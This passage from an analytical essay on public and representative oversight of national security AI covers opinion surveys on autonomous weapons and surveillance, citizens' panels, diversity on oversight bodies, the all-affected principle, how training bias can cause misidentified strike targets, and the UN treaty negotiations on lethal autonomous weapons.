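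Slingshot attributes the shift to replacing an abstract question with a specific one. That probably explains part of the shift, but the first question mentions mass surveillance just before it asks about war, and the second describes speed without mentioning casualties. An equally concrete question could have mentioned the girls' school in Minab, Iran, where US missiles killed more than 150 people in February, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). Some of Slingshot's respondents brought up the bombing of a girls' school themselves as evidence that AI targeting was failing, though AI's role in that strike is unclear.

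A 2015 online experiment in the United States, described in the research review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), produced a similar swing in support for autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives, but 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective.

These shifts may reflect real opinions. A weapon that protects soldiers and works better is easier to justify than one that does neither. Rivals' actions can also affect whether people think a weapon is justified. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed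 them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Someone can sensibly oppose developing these weapons in general but support it if other countries do so first, so a politician who quotes only one of the figures will misrepresent the public's views.

### Briefing people before asking them

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to address respondents' limited knowledge and slanted question wording. It briefs respondents on a proposal, shows them arguments for and against it, and asks how convincing they find each one before asking for a decision. Experts from each side review the text beforehand to check that the briefing is balanced and that the arguments are the strongest available.

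The programme used this method with 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. One proposal was for the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the proposal convincing, including that these weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who use them. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for the proposal convincing, including that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high.

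In the end 74% favoured the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Since at least 60% of respondents found an opposing argument convincing, at least 34% must have found one convincing and still favoured the treaty. An ordinary poll would have recorded only that they favoured it.

Support had been 81% in March 2024. The seven-point fall is probably more than chance, but two surveys are not enough to tell whether the wars in the months between them, the government's opposition or something else caused it.

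The briefing cannot fix every problem with the question. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) explains that the proposed treaty would cover both development and use, with a UN agency monitoring and enforcing it. People who wanted a ban but distrusted the UN had to accept or reject the whole package, as voters do in an election.

The result does not necessarily conflict with Gallup's, because a treaty would also restrain other countries, whereas Gallup's second question assumed that they had already gone ahead. Many Americans may want no country to have these weapons, but not want theirs to be the only one without them. ITIF's poll fits this reading, since 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against adversaries, even if it never deploys them.

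### The British survey and citizens' panel

The most relevant study for the ranking tool is *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (2025), which Powell, Oswald and Janjeva wrote for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It combined a survey with a citizens' panel of 33 people. For the survey, Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults online in late 2024, and separately interviewed a booster sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24 to report young adults' views more precisely (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025).

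Support for letting national security agencies process personal data depended heavily on the purpose.

| Purpose | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detecting foreign government spies | 75% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategy | 52% |
| Creating automated tools to predict behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing data with commercial organisations | 28% |

Press reports give different figures for public support for the predictive tools. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025) puts it at only one in ten people, but Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security* puts it at 42%. Marion Oswald, one of the study's three authors, works at Northumbria. Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*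 and the Turing Institute's own press release also give 42%. That figure is almost certainly correct, and "one in ten" may be a mishearing of "four in ten". Another 28% were opposed, and about 30% took neither side.

An agency could easily quote the wrong row of this table. The ranking tool is meant to stop terrorism, which 79% support investigating, but it works by predicting the behaviour of 100,000 people, most of them under no suspicion. The question about predictive tools is therefore a closer match, although it was about using data to create a tool, not about using the tool to score the respondent.

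Young and vulnerable adults were more wary. Among people aged 18 to 34, 49% supported national security agencies processing public social media posts, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Support was 52% among adults classed as vulnerable and 62% among the rest. For every type of data in the survey, including public posts, more than a fifth of adults were opposed.

Neither the survey nor the panel showed a strong preference for human over machine processing. Panel members supported machine learning if they had assurances about accuracy, fairness, safeguards and human oversight. Powell and colleagues concluded that people care as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion, and that robust oversight is a top priority whatever the purpose. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a much larger study, gathered the views of more than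 10,000 people in the UK on uses of AI in areas ranging from illegal migration to national security. It reports that they wanted independent oversight of every deployment.

The panel also learned about the existing legal safeguards. Oswald said that many people assumed the agencies receive minimal oversight, and were surprised and reassured to hear what the agencies must do before they collect data. Powell and colleagues infer that publicising the oversight system would probably increase trust significantly. That may be true, but more trust is only welcome if the safeguards work. People who hear about the judges who approve warrants will probably feel reassured, but they might feel less so if they also heard about the problems that Canadian and Dutch reviewers found. Whoever chooses the briefing can greatly influence what a panel of 33 people concludes.

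### Asking for a number

None of these surveys measured how many mistakes people would accept, which is the question that matters most for a cut-off. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes a nationally representative survey in Finland that did, to estimate what rate of false positives Finns thought justifiable when the authorities screen travellers for criminals and terrorists. The researchers asked about attitudes to passenger data and automated analysis, then gave each respondent a scenario with a stated number of false positives and asked for a trade-off between security and privacy. The scenario was set at an airport for some respondents and a ferry terminal for others, but the questions were otherwise the same.

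The agency with the ranking tool could ask the public how many innocent people investigators may look into to find one more real threat. Anyone who answers more than 60 favours the lower cut-off, and anyone who answers less favours the higher one. This would make a hidden judgement public, though officials would still have to decide how to combine the answers.

They would also have to say whether "look into" means a brief check of a file or a frozen bank account. *Developing the Citizen Summit Method* reports a broader criticism, that such questions treat privacy and security as abstract categories. How intrusive a check feels depends on who carries it out and what they can do next. A person who has had bad experiences with the police may give a lower number than a neighbour who hasn't, even if both value security equally.

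### Whether the public knows enough

The obvious objection is that most people know very little about the subject. In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, reported by Mother Jones, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. In the British study, only 15% were fully aware of the agencies' powers to collect data without people's knowledge (EuropaWire, *Public Opinion Divided on National Security Data Processing*, 2025). Computer Weekly adds that 61% understood the agencies' work slightly or not at all. *Trust without knowledge?* (Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas, 2025) found that the British public trusts the agencies highly but knows little about them. When Gallup asked Americans whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of five areas of military operations, between 20% and 32% said they didn't know.

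Advocates have a good reply to anyone who makes this objection on behalf of the executive. The same uninformed people elect the president, so if ignorance disqualifies their answers about surveillance, it also weakens the claim that they approved a surveillance policy by voting. Some questions also require less expertise than others. People need technical knowledge to estimate how many threats a tool will miss, but they can judge how much worse a missed threat is than a mistaken flag, as long as somebody explains what happens to the people the tool flags. The Maryland method shows that a survey can supply some of this information, but it cannot supply all of it, and the method takes respondents longer than an ordinary poll.

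### Samples and minorities

The Maryland survey drew its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and its response rate was 7.9%. The programme weighted the results by age, race, education, party and several other characteristics. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, but not for characteristics nobody measured. If people who distrust the government are less likely to join survey panels, for example, the sample will underrepresent them. The stated margin of error of three points doesn't include this bias. Only a large bias could turn 74% support into a minority, but a fairly small one could reverse a result like Gallup's 48% to 39%.

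Each member of a 33-person panel is 3% of the total, so the number who hold a view is weak evidence of how common that view is among the public. The panel is more useful for finding out why people hold a view and what would change their minds.

Even with a perfectly representative sample, a survey's overall result can hide the views of the people most affected. Suppose the agency surveys 1,000 of the 100,000 residents and asks whether it should use the lower cut-off. About 100 of those surveyed belong to the minority that receives half of the mistaken flags. If all 100 say no and 540 of the other 900 say yes, the overall result is 54% support, which doesn't show that every minority respondent was opposed.

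Pollsters can measure such a group's opinion more accurately by surveying more of its members. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, while one as large as Savanta's booster has a margin of about four. But the minority can still be outvoted. A defender of surveys could answer that elected governments also follow majorities, and that courts and constitutional rights exist to limit them. That is fair, but a survey can then only help to choose among policies that already respect those rights, and cannot show that the majority was entitled to impose the risk.

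### No duty to act

A government can ignore the public's answers. The US government opposed a ban on autonomous weapons when the Maryland programme asked the public about one, and more than a year later there was still no treaty. Officials can also cite whichever result suits them, such as the 53% who would develop autonomous weapons if rivals did so first or the 74% who want a treaty.

Public opinion has some influence even when leaders have no legal duty to follow it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo on members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. This supports the view that leaders respond to the public, but it also shows that public pressure can push them towards force as well as restraint. Leaders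 probably fear voters less over programmes that few voters have heard of.

### A standing panel with a right to a reply

A stronger proposal is a permanent citizens' panel that the government must respond to. For example, a country could draw 50 people by lot to serve for two years and replace half of them each year. The panel would choose some of its own questions, call witnesses and publish recommendations. The agency would have, say, 90 days to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

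Suppose the panel decides that investigators should look into no more than 20 innocent people for each extra threat they find. The lower cut-off would mean investigating 60, so the panel is in effect asking for the higher one. The agency could keep the lower cut-off, but it would have to defend that figure of 60 in public. It could no longer describe the choice as technical, and legislators and journalists could question it about the number. The residents would also find out that somebody had chosen the cut-off.

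The panel would have some protection from slanted wording because it would choose its own questions. A panel that objected to the answer choices in the advocacy group's poll could have added the option of buying from another supplier. Members would also have time to learn, and to return to a topic when the facts changed. A one-off panel can say that it supports machine learning if the tool is accurate and fair, but it will have disbanded before anyone knows whether the tool met those conditions. A standing panel could ask for the error rates a year later and withdraw its support if they were too high.

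The panel would have weaknesses of its own. Members who meet intelligence officials regularly may come to see the work as the officials do, which is a reason to keep replacing them. A panel of fifty people chosen by lot would include only about five from a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, so the majority could outweigh them as easily as in a survey. Members would need access to at least some secret evidence to judge a real system. The right to a reply would entitle the panel only to reasons, so an agency could answer every recommendation with a paragraph about operational necessity. To prevent this, the law creating the panel would have to require the agency to address the actual trade-off and let a legislature or court reject an inadequate answer.

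## The view that overseers should reflect the society they serve

Supporters of descriptive representation want citizens' panels to resemble the public. They want the same of the people who already oversee national security AI, such as members of review boards and ethics panels, and of the staff who build and test the tools.

Supporters of this view argue that representative oversight is more legitimate, because people accept decisions more readily from bodies that include people like them. They also argue that it leads to better decisions, because people with different experience notice different errors.

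Suppose the agency with the ranking tool appoints a board member from the community that investigators watched for ten years. She may notice that the tool treats regular payments abroad as a warning sign, when half the families she knows send money to grandparents. The tool then improves even if nobody in the community has heard of her. Or she may notice nothing, but the community may trust the agency more because she is on the board. That helps the agency, but residents are still as likely to be flagged by mistake. Evidence that representative oversight increases trust is therefore not evidence that it improves the tool, and vice versa.

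### When resemblance is worth its costs

Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, gave an influential account of when descriptive representation is worthwhile. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, answered her own question with a "contingent yes". She agrees with critics that the main test of representatives is whether they serve people's substantive interests, but thinks resemblance is worth paying for in four situations:

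- The group distrusts those in power, so its members communicate better with somebody who has shared their experience.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked them out and turned them into political positions.
- Society has long treated members of the group as unfit to rule, and seeing them in office changes that.
- Past discrimination has left the group with little attachment to the political system.

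The first two situations are mainly about quality. Distrust affects quality because people tell someone they trust things they would not tell an official. The ranking tool fits the second situation well. No party has a position on how many innocent people investigators may look into for each extra threat they find, so a representative has to rely on experience.

Mansbridge also separates deliberation, where a body tries to understand a problem, from aggregation, where it settles a conflict by counting votes. Left-handers should have a voice in deliberation about the design of surgical instruments, because they know things that right-handers may miss. But if the two groups' interests simply conflict, a right-handed legislator who needs left-handed votes can represent left-handers well enough. Finding out why the tool flags so many innocent members of a minority is a matter for deliberation,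 while deciding whether 30 more threats found are worth 1,800 more mistaken flags is largely a conflict of interests. Mansbridge's reason for accepting the right-handed legislator doesn't apply to appointed overseers, though, because they don't stand for election.

She gives several reasons why a disadvantaged group usually needs more than one representative, even though one is enough for deliberation in theory. Several representatives can develop new ideas together, are more willing to voice an unpopular view when they have company, and can sit on more of the committees where the detailed work happens. They can also show that members of the group disagree with each other.

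Later research partly supports the argument from legitimacy. Mansbridge (2023), in *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited*, cites studies showing that Black Americans are more likely to contact Black representatives, and that these representatives are more likely to answer Black citizens' requests for help, even from outside their districts. But she accepts the political scientist Katherine Tate's point that Black constituents who feel better represented do not trust the wider system more. The residents might likewise trust the new board member but still distrust the agency.

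### Canada's advisory group

Canada has tried to bring its security agencies into contact with outsiders, including people from communities that distrust them. In 2019 it created the National Security Transparency Advisory Group to advise the deputy minister of Public Safety Canada, the department's top civil servant, on making the agencies more open. Under the terms of reference in Public Safety Canada's *National Security Transparency Advisory Group (NS-TAG)*, the deputy minister appoints up to 11 members and can dismiss those who breach the terms. The group can only advise, and no rule reserves seats for particular communities.

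Its members have still been varied. Those who signed its 2022 report included a campaigner from Amnesty International and a co-founder of No Fly List Kids, a group of families with experience of false positives, whose children had trouble at airports because their names matched names on a security list. By 2024 the members included an Indigenous activist and an advocacy officer from the National Council of Canadian Muslims. A former national security adviser to the prime minister was a member both times.

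NS-TAG held eight sessions over about six months for its 2022 report, *How National Security and Intelligence Institutions Engage with Racialized Communities*. Members heard that many people saw the agencies' outreach as a box-ticking exercise or as cover for surveillance. Nader Hasan, a lawyer, described helping Muslim students whom the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had approached. Members were disturbed to hear that officers had in some cases discouraged people from getting legal advice. The service's director replied that this was against policy. The group recommended a strong firewall between outreach and intelligence collection.

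An agency would have trouble learning this from its own outreach if people suspected the outreach was surveillance, so the episode fits Mansbridge's point about distrust. But it is weak evidence that the group's composition mattered, because a less varied group could have invited the same lawyer.

The members also wanted every security agency to publish details of its AI activities and its efforts to reduce bias. They thought a more diverse AI workforce would probably be more alert to systemic bias, but that agencies would need training as well. They asked for data on who applies, who gets hired and who stays, but not for hiring quotas.

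Two years later, NS-TAG's *The Digitization of National Security* reported some of those numbers. Most agencies' workforces were becoming more representative, but the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, was falling further behind on visible minorities. Between 2019 and 2022, members of visible minorities rose from 11.4% to 12.9% of its staff but from 21.5% to 25.3% of the workforce it could recruit from, so the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 12. The group found almost no data on the people who research, design and deploy AI, and without it nobody can test whether diverse teams build fairer security tools. The intelligence service was a partial exception, where women made up 16.1% of science and technology workers.

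Public Safety Canada's *Summary of the Meeting of the National Security Transparency Advisory Group (NS-TAG)* reports that several members at a December 2024 meeting had the impression that the intelligence service's contact with ethnic, cultural and religious communities had increased trust. They also worried about consultation fatigue and about agencies treating communities in a merely transactional way. The agencies have their own reason to care about trust if, as the group's co-chairs argued in Policy Options, mistrust weakens the social resilience a country needs against many modern threats.

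### Expertise and recruitment in Britain and the United States

The UK Ministry of Defence chose the members of its AI ethics panel for their expertise, not to resemble the public. The panel has no decision-making power, and a senior ministry official chaired it when the ministry published its AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. The policy lists the members, who came from universities, industry and civil society. They included specialists in military ethics and a director of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, which gave the panel a real range of opinion.

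Outsiders can see from a list of members whom the ministry consulted, but not what they advised. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. Since people cannot take much reassurance from advice they never see, publishing these documents would help the panel's legitimacy whoever sat on it.

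Britain's intelligence agencies have concentrated on recruitment. Lomas and Ward (2022), in *Public Perceptions of UK Intelligence*, describe an effort to make male-dominated workforces more representative of the public. Richard Moore, then head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, used the hashtag #ForgetJamesBond to attract people who thought they were the wrong type for the service. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, got its first female director in 2023, and MI6 got its first female chief in 2025.

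Most of the British public already trusts the agencies, evidently without needing their workforce to be representative first. But the argument from legitimacy is mainly about groups with a reason to distrust the agencies, and Lomas and Ward note that there is little polling on how attitudes differ between groups.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and a week later he signed a separate order for the armed forces. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put officers in diversity roles on leave and moved to dismiss them, and some sued. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon later dropped "equitable" from its account of responsible AI.

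Oversight has also become less politically balanced. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still had only one member in April 2026, when it backed the government's powers under Section 702. That law allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the surveillance also picks up some Americans' messages. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that FBI searches of Americans' information under the law rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. A full board might also have backed the powers, but nobody from the other party was there to dispute the decision.

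### Evidence from juries

Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University makes the argument from quality for defence AI in *Creating a Curious, Ethical, and Diverse AI Workforce* (2020). She argues that people with a similar education and view of the world tend to miss the same problems and won't realise it until too late. She adds that one or two unusual members are not enough, because the majority will dismiss their experience. This is plausible, but she offers no measurements from defence teams, and the best measurements come from juries.

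Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010 for *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012). The pool of people called for jury service varied from day to day by chance, and some pools had no Black members. Juries from all-white pools convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the rates were 71% and 73%.

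Because chance determined the pool, the cases against Black defendants should have been about equally strong whether or not the pool included a Black member. The ten-point difference in conviction rates therefore means that outcomes depended partly on who was in the pool. The study does not establish which rate was closer to the truth, so it shows that composition changes decisions but not directly that it improves them. The effect is surprisingly large given that the Black member of the pool often did not end up on the jury. This may be because lawyers who used one of their limited challenges to remove that person had fewer left for others.

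In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Samuel Sommers showed six-person mock juries a video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, while others had four white members and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white ones. They also discussed more facts of the case (about 30 compared with 26) and made fewer factual errors (about 4 compared with 7).

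This is better evidence of quality because Sommers could check the jurors' statements against the video. Some of the improvement came from White jurors, who raised more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on mixed juries. They were also more lenient towards the defendant, even before discussion began. They may have taken more care, which differs from the usual explanation that diverse groups do better by pooling what they know. The study used only 29 juries, and race was likely to matter in the case they considered.

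Juries differ greatly from national security oversight boards. Jurors hear public evidence about one person and have to reach a verdict, whereas a board may study the error rates of a tool that scores 100,000 people. Board members also work together for years, so any extra care they take around unfamiliar people could wear off. Still, the Florida result suggests that Smith is too pessimistic about small numbers, at least where procedure gives everyone a vote.

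### Evidence from people who rate AI

The DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, is about AI, though not about security. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 123 American raters of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. Most AI developers collect too few ratings for each item to show whether groups disagree.

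Christopher Homan and colleagues analysed the judgements of 252 of the raters in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023). They found that the combination of ethnicity and gender affected judgements of safety, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A developer who balanced the raters by gender and by ethnicity separately could therefore still miss these effects.

For the ranking tool, the taggers do the work closest to that of the DICES raters. The DICES results make it more likely that taggers' judgments would also differ by background, for instance about messages in a dialect that only some of them speak. But the DICES raters did not judge intelligence material. Investigators also sometimes find out whether a threat was real, while no later event settles whether a chatbot's answer was safe.

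### The case against choosing by background

Opponents think a security service needs unity above all. Trump's order on the armed forces states that diversity programmes and the preferences that go with them "undermine leadership, merit, and unit cohesion". Hegseth told Pentagon staff in February 2025 that the dumbest phrase in military history was "our diversity is our strength", and that their strength was their unity. On this view, soldiers and analysts should think of themselves as members of one service, and officials who sort them by race or sex discourage this.

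Mansbridge thinks institutions that encourage people to identify with a subgroup can weaken national ties, though in some settings a subgroup draws people into the nation as a whole. Supporters can also point out that soldiers in a platoon may die if they distrust each other, whereas members of an oversight board are supposed to disagree before they approve something. The objection is therefore much stronger against sorting a fighting unit by background than against seeking variety on a board.

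The objection about merit is that choosing someone for their background denies a place to a more able candidate. An overseer who cannot follow a technical briefing will not catch errors, whatever her life experience. Mansbridge replies that adding a criterion loses almost no talent if many people meet it and the group is absent for reasons other than ability. Smith similarly denies that diversity lowers standards. Mansbridge's reply works well for women, who are half the population, but less well if a board needs a machine-learning specialist from a small community that has only three. Vetting may reduce that number further.

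Opponents also object to treating individuals as spokespeople for their group. The board member from the watched community might be a retired police officer who thinks the tool flags too few people, and her neighbours might strongly object to her speaking for them. Mansbridge considers this the greatest drawback, because it assumes that all members of a group share an essential nature. She proposes appointing several members of the group who disagree with each other, and justifying the seats by the group's history rather than by its members' supposed traits.

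Resemblance can also make people less vigilant, because constituents may assume that a representative who looks like them is serving their interests. Mansbridge points out that groups can learn to look past resemblance, as some Black organisations did when they opposed Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court. But those organisations could study his public record. A community whose representative works on secret files has much less information to judge by, so this risk is probably greater in national security than in a legislature.

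Finally, critics argue that attention to race and sex leaves out class, region, religion and politics. A board could have the right proportions of women and minorities and still consist entirely of lawyers from the capital. Mansbridge now shares part of this concern, and thinks the disappearance of working-class legislators may have helped authoritarian populists. The same criticism applies to the Canadian group, which only reimburses its members' expenses, so hourly workers may not be able to take the days off. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, also warns that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract citizens from asking whether those legislators can and will promote good policies. But the omission of class is a reason to choose the characteristics better, and paying members would be an easy start.

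### What a panel of 12 can cover

As an agency adds characteristics that its panel should reflect, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of seats. Suppose it wants to include women and men, minority and majority members, people with and without degrees, rural and urban residents, and religious and secular people. Those five traits, with two values each, give 32 combinations, so a panel of 12 will lack at least 20 of them. It might include a religious minority woman who has a degree and lives in a city, but no religious minority woman who left school at 16 and lives on a farm.

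The panel can do much better if it only needs to cover a few traits at a time. Any three of the five traits have eight combinations, and ten well-chosen people can cover all eight for every possible choice of three. If the five traits are being a woman, belonging to the minority, having no degree, living in the countryside and being religious, then five of the ten people each have exactly one trait and the other five each have exactly four. The panel's 12 seats can't cover any four traits, because four traits have 16 combinations.

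Such a panel would not mirror society, though, because half of those ten people belong to a minority that makes up only a tenth of the population. A proportionate panel of 12 would have one minority member, who could not represent both religious and secular members of the minority, or both rural and urban ones. If the agency drew the 12 by lot, there would be a 28% chance of having no minority member. An agency therefore has to choose between covering more kinds of experience and matching the population's proportions.

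Mansbridge's example of the left-handers suggests choosing the traits by asking whose experience bears on the decision. For the ranking tool, belonging to a community that investigators have watched matters more than living in the countryside. For a system that detects submarines, years at sea may matter more than any of the five traits. The panel can also hear from witnesses with experience its members lack, as the Canadian group did.

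## The view that the people targeted or watched should count

People who hold this view think that those who live where foreign drones operate, or whose messages a foreign agency reads, should also influence the values in the AI system. Even a panel that perfectly represented American society would include nobody living in the countries where US forces use AI to find targets.

### Who is affected

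The view rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a demanding version in 2007. He started from the problem that a democracy cannot vote on who may vote until it has an electorate. Countries usually decide who may vote by territory or nationality, and Goodin argued that these matter mainly as rough guides to whose interests are linked.

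He also argued that a vote should include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, not only those whom the decision actually affects. Suppose a country votes on whether to bomb a town abroad. If only those actually affected had a claim to take part, the townspeople would have none if the vote went against bombing, because nobody in the town would be harmed, and if it went in favour, their claim would come too late. Goodin's rule avoids this problem but comes close to giving the whole world a vote on nearly everything.

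The principle faces particular difficulties in war. Most people affected by a school budget live in the district that votes on it, but the civilians most affected by a war abroad have no vote on it. Goodin's version would also include the enemy's soldiers and a man planning a bombing. A defender can reasonably say that an interest in killing people doesn't count, but the interests of the family next door to the bomber still do, and officials can hardly consult that family about a strike without warning him.

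Surveillance affects a more mixed group. The 100,000 people in the ranking tool's files include citizens, who can vote, and foreign residents, who usually cannot vote but must obey the country's laws and pay its taxes. Giving these residents a say is easier to justify than giving one to people abroad, because the government already claims authority over the residents.

### Protection without a say

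The law of armed conflict protects civilians without giving them a say. Under the rule of *distinction*, forces may attack combatants and military objects but not civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or choosing a smaller bomb. Anews notes that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons.

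For many purposes, being protected matters more than having a say. A family whose house is on a target list would gain little from one vote among millions, but a commander who obeys the rules might save their lives. Proportionality still requires a value judgement much like the one in the ranking tool's cut-off, because the law gives no number for "excessive". The commander who makes that judgement answers only to his own side. He also has to know roughly what the weapon will hit, and *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't.

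Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk from military AI is acceptable, and that this decision should return to democratic deliberation. They draw on the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recommended an upper limit for its risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared with the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept.

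This remedy suits a targeting system much less well than a power station, whose neighbours are also voters. A legislature could deliberate carefully and still tolerate a high rate of mistaken strikes because none of its voters live where the missiles land.

### How bias leads to a wrong identification

Even a government that gives no weight to foreigners' wishes has a reason to learn from them, because the people harmed by a system's errors are often those its builders know least about. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists algorithmic bias among the dangers of autonomous weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how such bias could arise. AI systems are often brittle, meaning their performance drops quickly outside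 the conditions they learned from. Developers might train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each round of tuning then fits it more closely to the European tests, and it may perform badly in the tropics or East Asia. The example concerns terrain rather than ethnic groups, but the weapon's errors would harm the people who live in the untested terrain.

Suppose an army buys software that picks out hostile vehicles in drone video. Much of the training footage comes from an earlier war in which the drones were following militias, so nearly every pickup with men standing in the back belongs to a militia. The people who label the footage have never visited the region, and they mark a long, thin object on somebody's shoulder as a rifle, though it may be a hoe. The software learns to associate such pickups with militias and such objects with rifles.

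Testing can hide the problem. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 test images show familiar settings, where the software is wrong 1% of the time. The other 200 show the region where the army is about to fight, and the software is wrong on 30% of those. It makes 158 mistakes in all, so the developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.4%.

Then a farmer drives eight relatives home from the harvest, and the software marks his truck as hostile. The operator has seen the 98.4% figure, knows no more about local farming than the taggers did, and approves a strike. If nobody investigates, the army records the dead as militia, and the next version of the software is trained on that record.

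Surveillance tools can go wrong in a similar way. Many Arabic speakers use the word for "martyr" for both militants who die in attacks and bystanders who die in bombings. A tagger who knows only the first use may mark a funeral notice for a child as support for terrorism. Watch lists that allow for different spellings also falsely match people with common names more often than people with rare ones.

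IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, thinks that AI-driven weapons do not understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". Developers could reduce the risk by testing on many more images from the region where a weapon will be used and reporting the error rate for that region separately. But first they need someone to tell them about local life, for example that farm workers there ride in pickups.

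### The treaty talks in Geneva

The main formal way for foreign civilians to influence the rules is through their own governments. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

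In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text defining these weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The next month, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

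The proposal failed at the review conference in November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, described Russia using a similar tactic two years earlier. The conference compromised by giving the expert group two more years. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether its instrument should be binding.

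The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people. The second ban would remove much of the danger from bias, because a weapon that attacks only radar stations doesn't need to tell a farmer from a militiaman. But a binding treaty would do little for people under surveillance. It would also miss software that proposes targets for a person to approve, such as Israel's Lavender system, because the treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that the resolution set up only informal exchanges of views.

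### The votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons four years in a row.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
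| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly then votes on the committee's text. It approved the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and the next one by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The vote counts have changed little, but the requests have become stronger. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains that the 2025 text asked the Geneva talks to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called for negotiations.

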